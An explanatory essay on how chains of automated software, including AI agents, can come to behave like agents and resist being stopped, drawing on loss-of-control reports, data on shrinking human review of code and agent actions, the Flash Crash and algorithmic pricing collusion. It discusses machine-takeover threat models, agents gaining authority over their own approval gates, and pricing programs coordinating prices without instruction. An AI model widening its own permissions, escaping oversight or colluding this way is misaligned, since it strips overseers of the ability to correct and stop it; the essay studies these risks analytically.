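# How automated pipelines can come to act like agents without anyone intending it, and why they become hard to stop

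## The claim and the terms it needs

An automated pipeline is a chain of software, people and contracts in which one part's output triggers the next part's action. Large organisations run many of them, for ordering stock, approving loans or releasing software. Companies have recently begun to add AI agents, which are general-purpose AI systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little or no human oversight. Several writers on the risks of AI have argued, in different terms, that such a chain can come to behave like an agent, meaning that it can steer towards some outcome, work around obstacles and become very hard to stop, even though nobody planned this and no program in it seeks power.

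In an invented example, a supermarket company buys a forecasting model to predict how much milk each shop will sell. A year later it connects the forecast to an ordering program, because retyping the numbers wastes an hour a day. A buyer still approves every order, but the orders are nearly always fine, so the company stops requiring her approval for small orders, and later for all but the largest. Somebody adds a rule that sends an order to the next supplier on the list when the usual one can't deliver. The dairies offer a discount for a guaranteed monthly volume, and the company accepts.

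Then a manager blocks purchases from one dairy after a hygiene complaint. The ordering program treats the block as a shortage and orders from the next supplier on the list, a wholesaler that happens to sell the same dairy's milk. When the manager decides to switch the program off, he learns that the company must pay for the guaranteed volumes whether or not it takes the milk, and that nobody left on the staff has ever placed an order by hand.

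The forecasting model and the ordering program are components of this pipeline. The buyer's approval is a human check, a point where a person must approve, or can refuse, before the pipeline continues. Software engineers use "pipeline" for the automatic route from a programmer's change to a running product, and they call such points approval gates, as in *From Assistance to Agency* (2026), a paper on AI agents in those pipelines. A check can formally remain in place after it has stopped working. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that this happens because automated decisions arrive faster than a person can understand them, and the person keeps signing. It compares this to high-frequency trading, where people remained nominally responsible long after trades had become too fast for anyone to oversee. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the reviewer's side of the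 problem "consent fatigue".

### The argument in five steps

1. Organisations automate locally. Somebody hands one task to a machine because it saves money or time, and judges the change by its effect on that task. Nobody decides on the pipeline as a whole.
2. The automated parts interact in ways nobody planned. Each responds to the outputs of the others, and between them they can hold an outcome in place even when a person tries to change it.
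3. Competition punishes those who hold back. A firm that keeps its slow human checks loses business to firms that have dropped theirs, so automation goes on even where the managers have doubts.
4. Dependence builds up. Skilled staff leave, suppliers and customers adapt to the new speed, and the old way of doing the work disappears.
5. Interruption fails. When somebody finally wants to halt the thing, the people with the authority to do so lack the information or the time, or they find that the stop would cost more than they can bear.

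*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) probably contains the closest short statement of this argument in the AI literature. It describes people losing control through "small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves somebody time or money. The end state is "irreversible entanglement", in which people can no longer separate essential infrastructure and markets from AI without risking collapse. It compares this to the power grid, which a country could in principle switch off. Nobody seems to have set out all five steps in one place under the name "practical agency". The argument draws on several literatures, some of them much older than current AI systems.

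Each step can happen without the others. A tax office may become unable to work without its software even though it has no competitors. Dependence alone can make a pipeline hard to stop. A payroll system shows no agent-like behaviour, but stopping it for two months would be very painful. The unplanned interaction also makes partial measures fail. A manager who blocks one dairy gets the same milk by another route, and then has to either put up with the pipeline or stop all of it. But a pipeline that works around every obstacle is not much of a worry if one person can switch it off and the shops still have milk the next day.

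### Practical agency, interruption, coupling, alignment

As a working definition, a system has practical agency if it steers towards an outcome and compensates for obstacles, whatever happens inside it. Philosophers ask for more than this, and Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents Without Agency*, dispute the usual assumption that agency belongs to an individual. But there is precedent for a behavioural definition. The two editions of the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by a large international group of experts, define capabilities such as deception purely by a system's outputs and their effects, and leave open whether anything in the system resembles human thought.

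Interruption, or a stop, means halting an activity while it is under way. Fines, lawsuits and product recalls may do a great deal of good, but they aren't interruptions because they come afterwards. Interruptibility is the degree to which someone with the authority to stop a system can do so in time and without unacceptable losses. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, use a similar idea when they sort loss-of-control scenarios by "persistence", which is how difficult it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun.

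Someone can lack this ability in two ways, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener distinguished with a medical comparison in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). A paralysed patient cannot move, while a patient with locomotor ataxia may have sound muscles and motor nerves but falls over because he cannot feel where his limbs are. Similarly, the operator of a fast machine may have a working switch but not know that the moment to use it has come. The supermarket's manager had the opposite problem, since he knew exactly what he wanted to stop but could not stop it.

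Tight coupling is the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for parts linked so closely that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. If the ordering program sends its orders to the dairies within seconds, a bad forecast becomes a binding purchase before anyone can check it. If the orders wait in a queue overnight, somebody can look at them in the morning. Both arrangements use the same components, so an organisation can choose how tightly to couple them, at least early on.

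Alignment is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. This is hard to pin down even for a single model, because, as the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes, misalignment can refer to the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. Pipelines add a further difficulty, because every component can do what its owner asked and still contribute to a result nobody wanted. The forecasting model may predict sales accurately, the ordering program may keep every shelf full, and the dairy's own software may sell exactly what the contract provides for, but the company still pours milk away because the guaranteed volume is more than its customers drink. Even perfect alignment would not remove the need for a way to stop a system. Stix and colleagues point out that ordinary malfunctions might still occur in a world that had solved alignment,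 and could set off a loss of control.

### How this differs from a machine takeover

In the more familiar scenario, one very capable model acquires goals of its own and seizes power. The argument is that almost any goal is harder to achieve while an overseer can interfere, so a capable system with the wrong goal has an incentive to escape oversight. The 2025 Safety Report illustrates this with a hypothetical machine whose sole goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead." It also describes weaknesses in the mathematical models behind the argument. Some key ones assume, for simplicity, that every way of generalising from training is equally likely, which is wrong, and many rely on a system's "goals", which nobody can yet observe directly in general-purpose AI models.

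The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what such a scenario requires. The system must be capable of undermining human control, it must have a propensity to do so, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. Opportunity depends on how critical the setting is (a power grid or a payment system, for example), what the system can access, and which actions it is allowed to take.

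The pipeline argument still requires an opportunity, but it doesn't require any component to be capable of outwitting its operators or inclined to try. It depends instead on premises about how people behave, namely that managers keep removing checks as long as each removal is beneficial, that firms that hesitate lose out to rivals, and that organisations fail to maintain their fallbacks. Investigators can test these premises in existing firms.

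Objections to one scenario therefore mostly miss the other. Showing that language models have no stable goals would weaken the takeover scenario but wouldn't affect the supermarket example. If someone showed that companies routinely switch off misbehaving software with only modest losses, that would seriously weaken the pipeline argument, but not the takeover scenario, where the system resists being switched off. The remedies differ too. A contract clause or a rehearsed manual procedure can make it possible to stop a pipeline, because nothing in the pipeline is planning a response, but either would be a weak defence against a hostile superintelligence.

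The two can also reinforce each other. A company that has spent years widening its software's permissions has built the kind of environment where a misaligned model could do the most harm. The 2026 Safety Report predicts pressure toward wider permissions, because limiting a system's permissions and access takes time and money.

### Passive and active loss of control

Loss of control, in the broad sense, means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems whose effects matter to them. The 2025 Safety Report distinguishes a passive form from an active one. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI systems that are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop overseeing them. The report adds that competition can lead companies and governments to delegate more than they otherwise would. In active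 loss of control, the systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by hiding what they are doing or making themselves hard to shut down.

The 2026 edition keeps the distinction but moves it to a footnote, which describes passive loss of control as the result of broad adoption and over-reliance. Its main text deals with the active form. The 2025 edition noted that passive scenarios had received particularly little study, but there is some evidence for the habits behind them. The 2026 edition cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help and were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. The task was small and little was at stake, so the result can't safely be extended to a bank's risk department, but it is consistent with the argument.

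A change in wording between the two editions is more relevant to pipelines than the footnote. The 2025 edition described a loss-of-control scenario as one with "no clear path to regaining control", while the 2026 edition describes it as one in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The newer wording includes cases where people know how to regain control but would have to give up a great deal to do it. The supermarket is a smaller case of the same problem.

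Other official definitions fit pipelines less well. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes, defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Operators could shut down every model in a pipeline on different days, with a replacement ready for each, and never interrupt the pipeline. Stix and colleagues exclude human disempowerment as too uncertain for their method, so their scale also omits the slow loss of influence that Jan Kulveit and others call gradual disempowerment. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) comes closer with "gradual or accumulative" loss of control, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society's resilience and no single agent or event is the cause.

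A pipeline with practical agency falls between passive and active loss of control. People lose control of it passively when they delegate work to it and stop checking. But once it compensates for obstacles, its behaviour also undermines control. The rerouted milk order defeated the manager's decision as effectively as a disobedient clerk would have. Whether this counts as active depends on whether the term requires a single system to have a propensity to undermine control. The 2025 Safety Report acknowledges that the field has no standard terminology for these scenarios.

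### Where the argument comes from

Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, argued in a 1960 article that people may not always be able to interfere with a machine they have made. They may understand what it is doing only when it is too late, because people and machines work on different time scales. His example is a bottle factory that needs no clever machine, only a program for maximum productivity. Its owner may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

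Langdon Winner, a political theorist, wrote about technology out of control in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that serious accidents will occasionally happen in some systems, such as nuclear plants, however careful the staff are, because the parts interact in ways nobody foresees and tight coupling leaves no time to recover.

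Scott Alexander's blog post *Ascended Economy?* (2016) applied the idea to whole companies. A firm that makes car batteries replaces its inventor with an algorithm, its workers with robots and its chief executive with business-running software, and each replacement makes financial sense. But the firm loses the other purposes that people had brought to it, such as the inventor's wish to improve the world, the workers' wish to support their families and the executive's wish for a yacht. In the extreme case, companies trade only with each other, as when a steelmaker sells steel to a maker of mining robots and buys the robots it makes. Alexander doubted much of this. He argued that companies arise to sell to people, or to other companies that do, so a closed loop would have to form by accident, and he ended by saying that he didn't expect the future to look like this.

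Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe (2019) introduced the term "structural risk" for harm that comes from the way a technology changes everyone's situation and incentives. Investigators who look only for a malfunction or a culprit will miss this kind of harm. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano expected either a slow catastrophe, as machine learning makes us better at getting whatever we can measure, or a sudden breakdown, after patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence have come to dominate a system. He rejected the picture of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise. Andrew Critch coined "robust agent-agnostic process" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) for a process that tends to run its course no matter who carries out the steps.

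Christiano discussed the difficulty of stopping again in an interview on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk. He imagined humanity delegating its work to a hundred billion artificial employees. Eventually, he said, nobody could reverse the change, because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the artificial "people", would oppose it.

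## How organisations build a pipeline one step at a time

Delegation on the scale Christiano imagined can happen without anyone deciding on it as a whole. For example, four departments at a hypothetical online kitchen equipment retailer might each automate part of their own work over three years.

The retailer's planners spend two days a week predicting sales in a spreadsheet, until they find a forecasting model that is more accurate than they are. The pricing team automates next. Rival shops change their prices overnight, and the retailer loses half a day's sales before anybody notices in the morning, so the team buys a program that is allowed to change any price by up to 10% in either direction. Purchasing then connects the forecast to an ordering program, because its buyers have been copying figures from one screen to another. Orders above €5,000 still need a buyer's approval. Suppliers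 offer a 2% discount for payment within ten days, but the finance clerks keep missing the deadline because they compare every invoice by hand with the order and the delivery note. Finance is therefore the last team to automate, with a program that pays whenever the three documents match.

It is hard to find a mistake in any of these decisions. Each department head compared the program with the old way of working, kept a limit or a check where an error would be expensive, and could show an improvement in the figure the company uses to judge that department. But a price cut on Monday can now raise sales on Tuesday, the forecast on Wednesday and orders on Thursday, and the money leaves the bank the following week. If every order stays under €5,000, the pricing program makes the price cut and no person decides anything after it.

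Nobody is responsible for the whole chain. The head of pricing is responsible for prices and the head of finance for payments. The IT department maintains the connections, but it is responsible for whether messages arrive, not whether an order was a good idea. The chief executive has authority over all four departments, but she saw only four modest software purchases, spread over three years. Nobody had planned to automate everything from prices to payments, so she never received a proposal to do it.

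### Why the reviewer goes

Suppose one purchasing cycle, from fresh sales data to a placed order, takes 60 minutes, 20 for the programs and 40 for a buyer's review. Removing the review makes the cycle three times as fast. Later the IT department installs better software, and the machine time falls to 2 minutes. The cycle now takes 42 minutes with the review and 2 without it, so removing the review makes it 21 times as fast. In general, if $m$ is the machine time and $r$ the review time, removing the review multiplies the speed by $1 + r/m$, which grows without limit as $m$ shrinks.

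| Machine time | Cycle with review | Cycle without review | Gain in speed | Reviewers needed to keep up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 min | 60 min | 20 min | 3 times | 2 |
| 10 min | 50 min | 10 min | 5 times | 4 |
| 2 min | 42 min | 2 min | 21 times | 20 |

The buyer works as fast as before, and dropping her review would still save 40 minutes per cycle, but the company could now do more with those 40 minutes. The new software is ten times faster than the old, taking 2 minutes instead of 20. Whoever paid for it will notice that, with the review in place, the cycle has only shortened from 60 minutes to 42.

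The company could hire more buyers and let them review orders in parallel. The last column of the table shows how many it would need if the programs started each new cycle as soon as they finished the previous one. It could also review only a sample of orders. Checking one in ten brings the average cycle down to 6 minutes, which is seven times as fast as checking them all and a third as fast as checking none. Many companies would presumably settle for something like this, then have to make the same calculation again after the next upgrade.

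Mistakes complicate the picture less than one might hope. Let $v$ be what a cycle earns and $L$ the average loss per cycle that the review would have prevented. Ignoring the buyer's wages, the company earns more per hour without the review as long as

$$\frac{L}{v} < \frac{r}{m+r}.$$

Faster components make it profitable to tolerate worse errors. When machine time is 20 minutes, the review is worth keeping if it prevents losses of more than two thirds of what a cycle earns. If machine time falls to 2 minutes, that threshold rises to 95%.

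This arithmetic depends on some strong assumptions. Every extra cycle has to be worth as much as the last one, but a shop that reorders whisks once a day gains nothing from being able to do it 21 times as fast. The losses also have to be small enough to average out, so the average is a poor guide if a single bad order could bankrupt the company. The arithmetic fits best where there is a long backlog of work and most errors are easy to undo, as is often the case in software development.

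### What happened to review in software companies

Software development also has the best records. Programmers submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague traditionally reviews before anyone merges it into the product, and the system logs every step. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used such logs from a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within twelve months. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools, and estimated the general trend from colleagues whose AI use didn't change in the same months.

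Monthly pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, from 21.2 to 44.3. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute a smaller increase, about 1.46-fold, to AI. They are less sure of its size than its direction because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how heavily to use them. They regard the figures as an upper bound for the industry because the company had unlimited tool budgets and many new code repositories.

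Total volume grew 3.1 times while the number of people reviewing grew only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved silently stayed at about half. Among changes that did get a written comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours before the rush, more than 114 at the peak and still more than about 73 in 2026. The company kept pace by sending a smaller share of its changes through written human review.

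This is roughly what one would expect from the arithmetic, except that people did not stop reviewing. The number of changes tripled, so even at 68%, humans reviewed more changes than before, but their reviews did not keep pace with the total.

He and colleagues found no clear loss of quality. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly. The share that developers eventually merged drifted from 91% to 85%, which they describe as essentially flat, though this is weak evidence of quality because a more lenient review lets more through. They also checked whether developers who merged an AI-written change were unusually likely to open a bug fix within the following week, compared with how often they opened a new feature, and found a difference of 0.3 percentage points, well within chance. None of these measures would pick up outages, or code that becomes hard to maintain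 two years later, and the researchers say they can't rule out such problems. But a manager at this company looking at the available numbers in April 2026 would have had little reason to bring the old reviews back.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations, comparing the first quarter of 2024 with the three quarters up to June 2026. Formal human review mostly survived in these projects. About 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use had a human review, the same as before. The rate for those with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when contributors were weighted equally.

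The number of review comments fell much more. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Bodkin and colleagues cautiously interpret this as a sign of reduced attention. Longer changes could also explain part of the drop, since the median regular contributor submitted nearly three times as much code as in 2024, and a reviewer who leaves two comments on every change leaves fewer per line when changes get longer. The study's most worrying finding is that, for accounts that use automation to merge at least 300 changes in a quarter, the share of those changes reviewed by people fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% at the low point of the later period. The fall was smaller among projects that were active throughout.

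Other studies of open-source software give mixed results on how closely people review AI-written code. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person and an AI together closed without any explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five coding agents it examined drew more comments on average than human ones, although people merged the agents' work faster. It counted comments per change, not per line, which may explain some of the disagreement. At the company with the target, too, AI-written changes received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes by the same author. There is a great deal more code to review, but the evidence doesn't show that people review code less carefully because an AI wrote it.

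We know how far this has gone at the companies that build the models mainly from their own statements. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Bodkin and colleagues also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

### What an approval is worth

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each command before it ran, so its usage data can show how people get used to a check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent),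 compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something looks wrong.

That reading is plausible, and it does not fit well with a simple account in which people just stop paying attention. In the same study, Anthropic also looked at business customers who build their own agents on its models. It estimated that a human was involved in some way in 73% of the agents' actions and that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible. However, Claude itself classified the actions, and nearly half of them were in software engineering, with no other field accounting for more than a few per cent. Human involvement was also lower for complex tasks (67%) than for simple ones (87%). Anthropic suggests this is partly because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many.

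Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Before making auto mode the default in August 2026, the company tested whether people would refuse a dangerous request. It had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through, replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. An automatic check, which examines each action and blocks the ones that look harmful, stopped 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate for dangerous commands fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

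Anthropic sells the product and designed the test, and paid testers have less to lose than people working on their own files. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that constant requests for confirmation don't produce safe behaviour, but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims and pointed out that the automatic check still missed 11% of the commands. Even heavily discounted for these reasons, the result gives uncomfortable support to the first step of the pipeline argument. The retailer's buyer probably isn't catching much either by her four-hundredth order of the week, and a company that replaces a tired human reviewer with a good automatic check may well be making that step safer.

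### From advice to changing the rules

The retailer's forecast began as advice that a planner could ignore. The ordering program acts on its own, but within a limit that people set. The purchasing department might raise that limit, as the supermarket did, because its buyers hardly ever change an order. A year later, somebody might suggest saving a quarterly meeting by letting the program adjust each supplier's limit according to that supplier's record. If the department agrees, the program will determine which of its own orders a person sees.

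*From Assistance to Agency* distinguishes two kinds of authority an agent can have over a software delivery pipeline. An agent with "data-plane" authority can act within a single run, for example by writing a repair or repeating a test. One with "control-plane" authority can change the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies or approval gates. The paper warns that small extensions of authority can compound. An agent that is allowed to write repairs today might later get permission to edit the workflow or the thresholds for releasing software, and each extension can look justified by itself.

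So far this is a warning, because no system that *From Assistance to Agency* examined allowed an agent to change the rules of a pipeline without human approval. The paper suggests that this restraint is not a coincidence, since earlier waves of release automation also sped up the work without immediately taking the decision to release away from people. The paper relied partly on vendors' public documentation, which may flatter the products. It also found that none of the systems had built-in safety guarantees that would hold without the surrounding permissions and approvals. In most of them, approval means a person accepts a pull request, so if pull requests get less human review, as they did at the company with the doubling target, the pipeline's rules are less protected too.

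Some organisations already plan to go further. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described a ladder of AI adoption, and Bodkin and colleagues report that Anthropic is on the third step and "pushing toward 4". On the fourth step, Claude starts most of the agents, hundreds or thousands of them run at once, and people monitor only the exceptions.

### Cheaper connections

For a long time, the work of connecting programs slowed this process. The retailer's forecasting and ordering programs came from different vendors, so somebody had to write and maintain code to translate between them. If each of $n$ programs needs its own link to every other, there are $n(n-1)/2$ links to maintain, which is 6 for the retailer's four programs and 1,225 for fifty.

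Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, expect AI agents to change this. If fifty components all connect through one shared protocol, they need only fifty links. Companies' earlier attempts at shared connections often failed because they relied on rigid data formats that broke whenever somebody changed a program at either end. Klein and Wieczorek argue that language models can cope with such changes by working out what a field in an unfamiliar database means and writing the translation themselves. They predict that large firms in fast-changing fields will give way to many small specialised providers with a thin layer of coordination between them. They have founded a company that builds this kind of infrastructure, which is a reason to treat the forecast with some care.

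In their model, total cost consists of maintaining the links, verifying the results, and general governance. Cheap links therefore make long chains worthwhile only if the cost of verifying a task grows more slowly than the number of providers involved in it. That can happen when the same tests work for many combinations of providers, but not when providers affect each other in ways that need a separate check for each combination.

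Klein and Wieczorek assume that somebody pays for the verification. A company that skips it gets the cheap connections immediately and discovers the errors later. The review-time arithmetic suggests that some companies will skip it, though nobody seems to have measured how many.

### Who answers for the whole

If asked what would catch an absurd order, each of the retailer's department heads would name another department's check. The pricing team assumes that a buyer would notice. The buyers see only the large orders and assume that finance wouldn't pay for an absurd one. The finance program checks that the invoice matches the order, and an absurd order would pass that check because the ordering program did place it.

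Political philosophers call this the problem of many hands. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, there may be nobody who did or knew enough to be responsible for it. In experiments by Mosier and colleagues (1996), cited by Bodkin and colleagues, people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to trust automation blindly. If this finding carries over to companies, dividing responsibility among four departments weakens the checking in all of them, even before anything goes wrong. Making one person responsible for the result doesn't solve the problem if that person can't understand or control the process. Elish (2019) called such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact in a crash.

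*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of the ways AI could harm whole societies, lists diffusion of responsibility first among six types of risk. The first question in its decision tree for sorting harms is whether a unified group, such as a company or an army, is primarily accountable for creating the technology. If no such group is, the harm belongs to the first type. The other five types depend on what the creators expected or intended, which is hard to ask about when there is no single set of creators.

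One of their invented stories shows how harm can build up even when no one does much wrong. Scientists publish an algorithm that answers questions about people from public data. Employers use it to ask whether an applicant is likely to be arrested within a year, and turn away innocent people who resemble past offenders. Some of those people can't find work and steal to meet basic needs. The police use the same algorithm to decide whom to investigate, so they arrest more of the unemployed, and those arrests lead the algorithm to predict more arrests. Courts try to intervene but struggle to find legal grounds for restricting the use of public information.

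The kitchen retailer doesn't fit this first type neatly. It is a company, so it would count as a unified group in Critch and Russell's tree, and the next question would be what it expected to happen. But responsibility is already divided inside the company. "The company did it" may be a good enough answer for a court, but it isn't much help to somebody who wants to change what the chain does on a Thursday afternoon, because four department heads each control a quarter of it.

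Outside suppliers make the division harder to repair. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) describes how a user's agent can pass a task to a software provider's agent, after which parts of the work may go to other providers' agents. The user has only a partial or indirect view of what each agent does, and providers may bundle their services partly to minimise the information they share. A retailer could bring its four department heads together, but if its ordering agent deals with the agents of thirty suppliers, some of which rent their agents from other companies, it may not know who else it needs to consult.

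## How automated parts produce behaviour nobody designed

Nobody can predict what a pipeline will do by inspecting its parts one at a time, because some of its behaviour comes from how the parts affect each other. Feedback can happen when one part's output changes another part's input and the effect eventually returns to the first part. Parts that run on the same model may also make correlated errors, meaning that they make the same mistake and so appear to confirm one another. There can also be unplanned coordination, where parts settle into joint behaviour that nobody told them to adopt.

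### Feedback

The kitchen retailer's pricing program might cut prices whenever the warehouse is too full. When it makes saucepans cheaper, more people buy them, the forecast rises, and the ordering program orders more stock. If the forecast treats a one-week rush as lasting demand, the warehouse ends up even fuller and the pricing program cuts the price again. Engineers call this positive feedback, because each cycle adds to the disturbance. Negative feedback works against the disturbance, as when a thermostat turns on the heating in a cold room. The supermarket's ordering program did something similar when it replaced the milk the manager had blocked. Practical agency requires negative feedback, because positive feedback doesn't keep anything steady.

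The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 is probably the best-documented case of positive feedback between automated systems. That afternoon, American share indices that were already down by more than 4% fell another 5 to 6% within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), reconstructs the events. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) contains an edited version of the report's summary.

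At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis (futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to account for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell very rapidly, passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than they had started with. The high volume therefore didn't mean, as it often does, that there were plenty of willing buyers, but the selling program responded to it by selling faster.

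A deliberately simple model shows how such a rule can run away. Let $B$ be the volume that would trade each minute without the program, and suppose that every contract the program sells causes $g$ contracts' worth of trading within the minute, counting the sale itself. Then

$$V_{t+1} = B + 0.09\,g\,V_t.$$

If traders resell each contract enough to make $g = 5$, volume settles at about 1.8 times its normal level. At $g = 10$ it settles at ten times normal, and above about 11 it never settles. Nobody knows the value of $g$ for that afternoon, and it surely changed from minute to minute. But the same selling rule can be harmless or disastrous depending on what other firms' programs do with the contracts.

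The fund company had previously made a sale at least as large, using both manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, while this time the whole sale took 20 minutes.

At 2:45:28 an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then began to recover. The program that had been feeding the loop kept selling until about 2:51, even as prices rose rapidly. The regulators' staff credit the pause with giving buyers time to return. We can't tell from one episode how much further prices would have fallen without the pause.

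Pauses elsewhere made matters worse. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop after a large price move so that people could check the data and the risks. A significant number of these firms then withdrew from the market entirely, according to MarketWatch's text. Some sell orders found no real buyers and went through at placeholder prices as low as one cent a share, while some purchases went through at $100,000 a share. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, and the exchanges later cancelled the ones they judged clearly erroneous. Each firm had good reason to pause, but trading at normal prices depended on some of them continuing to buy.

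The selling program was one of several causes. Worries about Greek debt had already unsettled the market, and many other investors were selling. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined records of individual trades over four days and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at each price before slower traders could react. American prosecutors also charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and he pleaded guilty to this kind of manipulation in 2016. Neither the fund company nor the firms trading with it wanted a market in which a share could sell for a cent. The crash is good evidence that automated parts can combine to produce an outcome their operators don't want, but weak evidence for practical agency,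 because E-mini prices were nearly back to their earlier level by 3:08.

### Checkers that share a mistake

Adding AI reviewers helps much less when they share a blind spot. Suppose the retailer has three AI reviewers check each order. If each misses one bad order in ten and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one bad order in a thousand. But if half of each reviewer's misses come from a blind spot they all share, all three will miss about 5% of bad orders, fifty times as many, and a fourth reviewer will hardly help. If $p$ is each reviewer's miss rate and $s$ is the share of those misses that come from the common blind spot, the combined miss rate can't fall below $sp$, however many reviewers the company adds.

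Agents that run on the same model, or on models with similar training, can fail together on an unusual input. *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer by the Australian AI research organisation Gradient Institute, calls the extreme case "monoculture collapse". To the person watching, it looks like several reviewers reaching the same conclusion with high confidence. The concern was largely theoretical when the institute first described it in mid-2025, but the institute now cites a study of more than 350 language models. When two models in the study both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. The overlap was greatest among the largest and most accurate models, and choosing models from different companies did not remove it.

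Two models picking at random among the three wrong answers of a four-option question would agree a third of the time, so 60% is well above chance on a test of that kind. Some of the excess may arise only because certain wrong answers mislead people and machines alike. Benchmark questions are also very different from purchase orders. But the result is directly relevant to the software company that He and colleagues studied, where automated review spread as human review declined. If the reviewing model resembles the model that wrote the code, its approval is less reliable than it appears. Gradient Institute adds that a model may rate reasoning in its own style more favourably.

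Adding a different kind of check can help more than adding another model. A simple rule that rejects any order for more than a year's supply of whisks is unlikely to miss the same errors as a language model.

### High prices without an agreement

Pricing programs can apparently coordinate without the proposal and acceptance that coordination normally requires. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) had two simple learning programs compete in a simulated market. In every round, each program chose a price, observed its profit and adjusted its estimate of how well that price pays. Each could see the previous round's prices but had no other contact with its rival, and nobody had instructed it to cooperate.

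To measure the outcome, Calvano and colleagues compared the average profit $\pi$ that the programs eventually earned with the profit $\pi_N$ under ordinary competition and the profit $\pi_M$ that a single monopolist would make from both products:

$$\Delta = \frac{\pi - \pi_N}{\pi_M - \pi_N}.$$

A value of 0 means full competition and 1 means the programs earn as much as a monopolist would. In the main experiments the value was typically between 0.7 and 0.9. The programs might have earned high profits only because they had failed to learn how to compete, so the researchers tested this by forcing one program to undercut the other for a single round. The rival cut its own price in response, which made the undercutting unprofitable, and over the following rounds both programs raised their prices back towards the old, high level.

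This case comes closer to the working definition of practical agency than the Flash Crash does. When somebody outside pushed the price down, the two programs together brought it back up. A shopkeeper who tried to start a price war by hand would face the same response, whether or not the pair counts as an agent.

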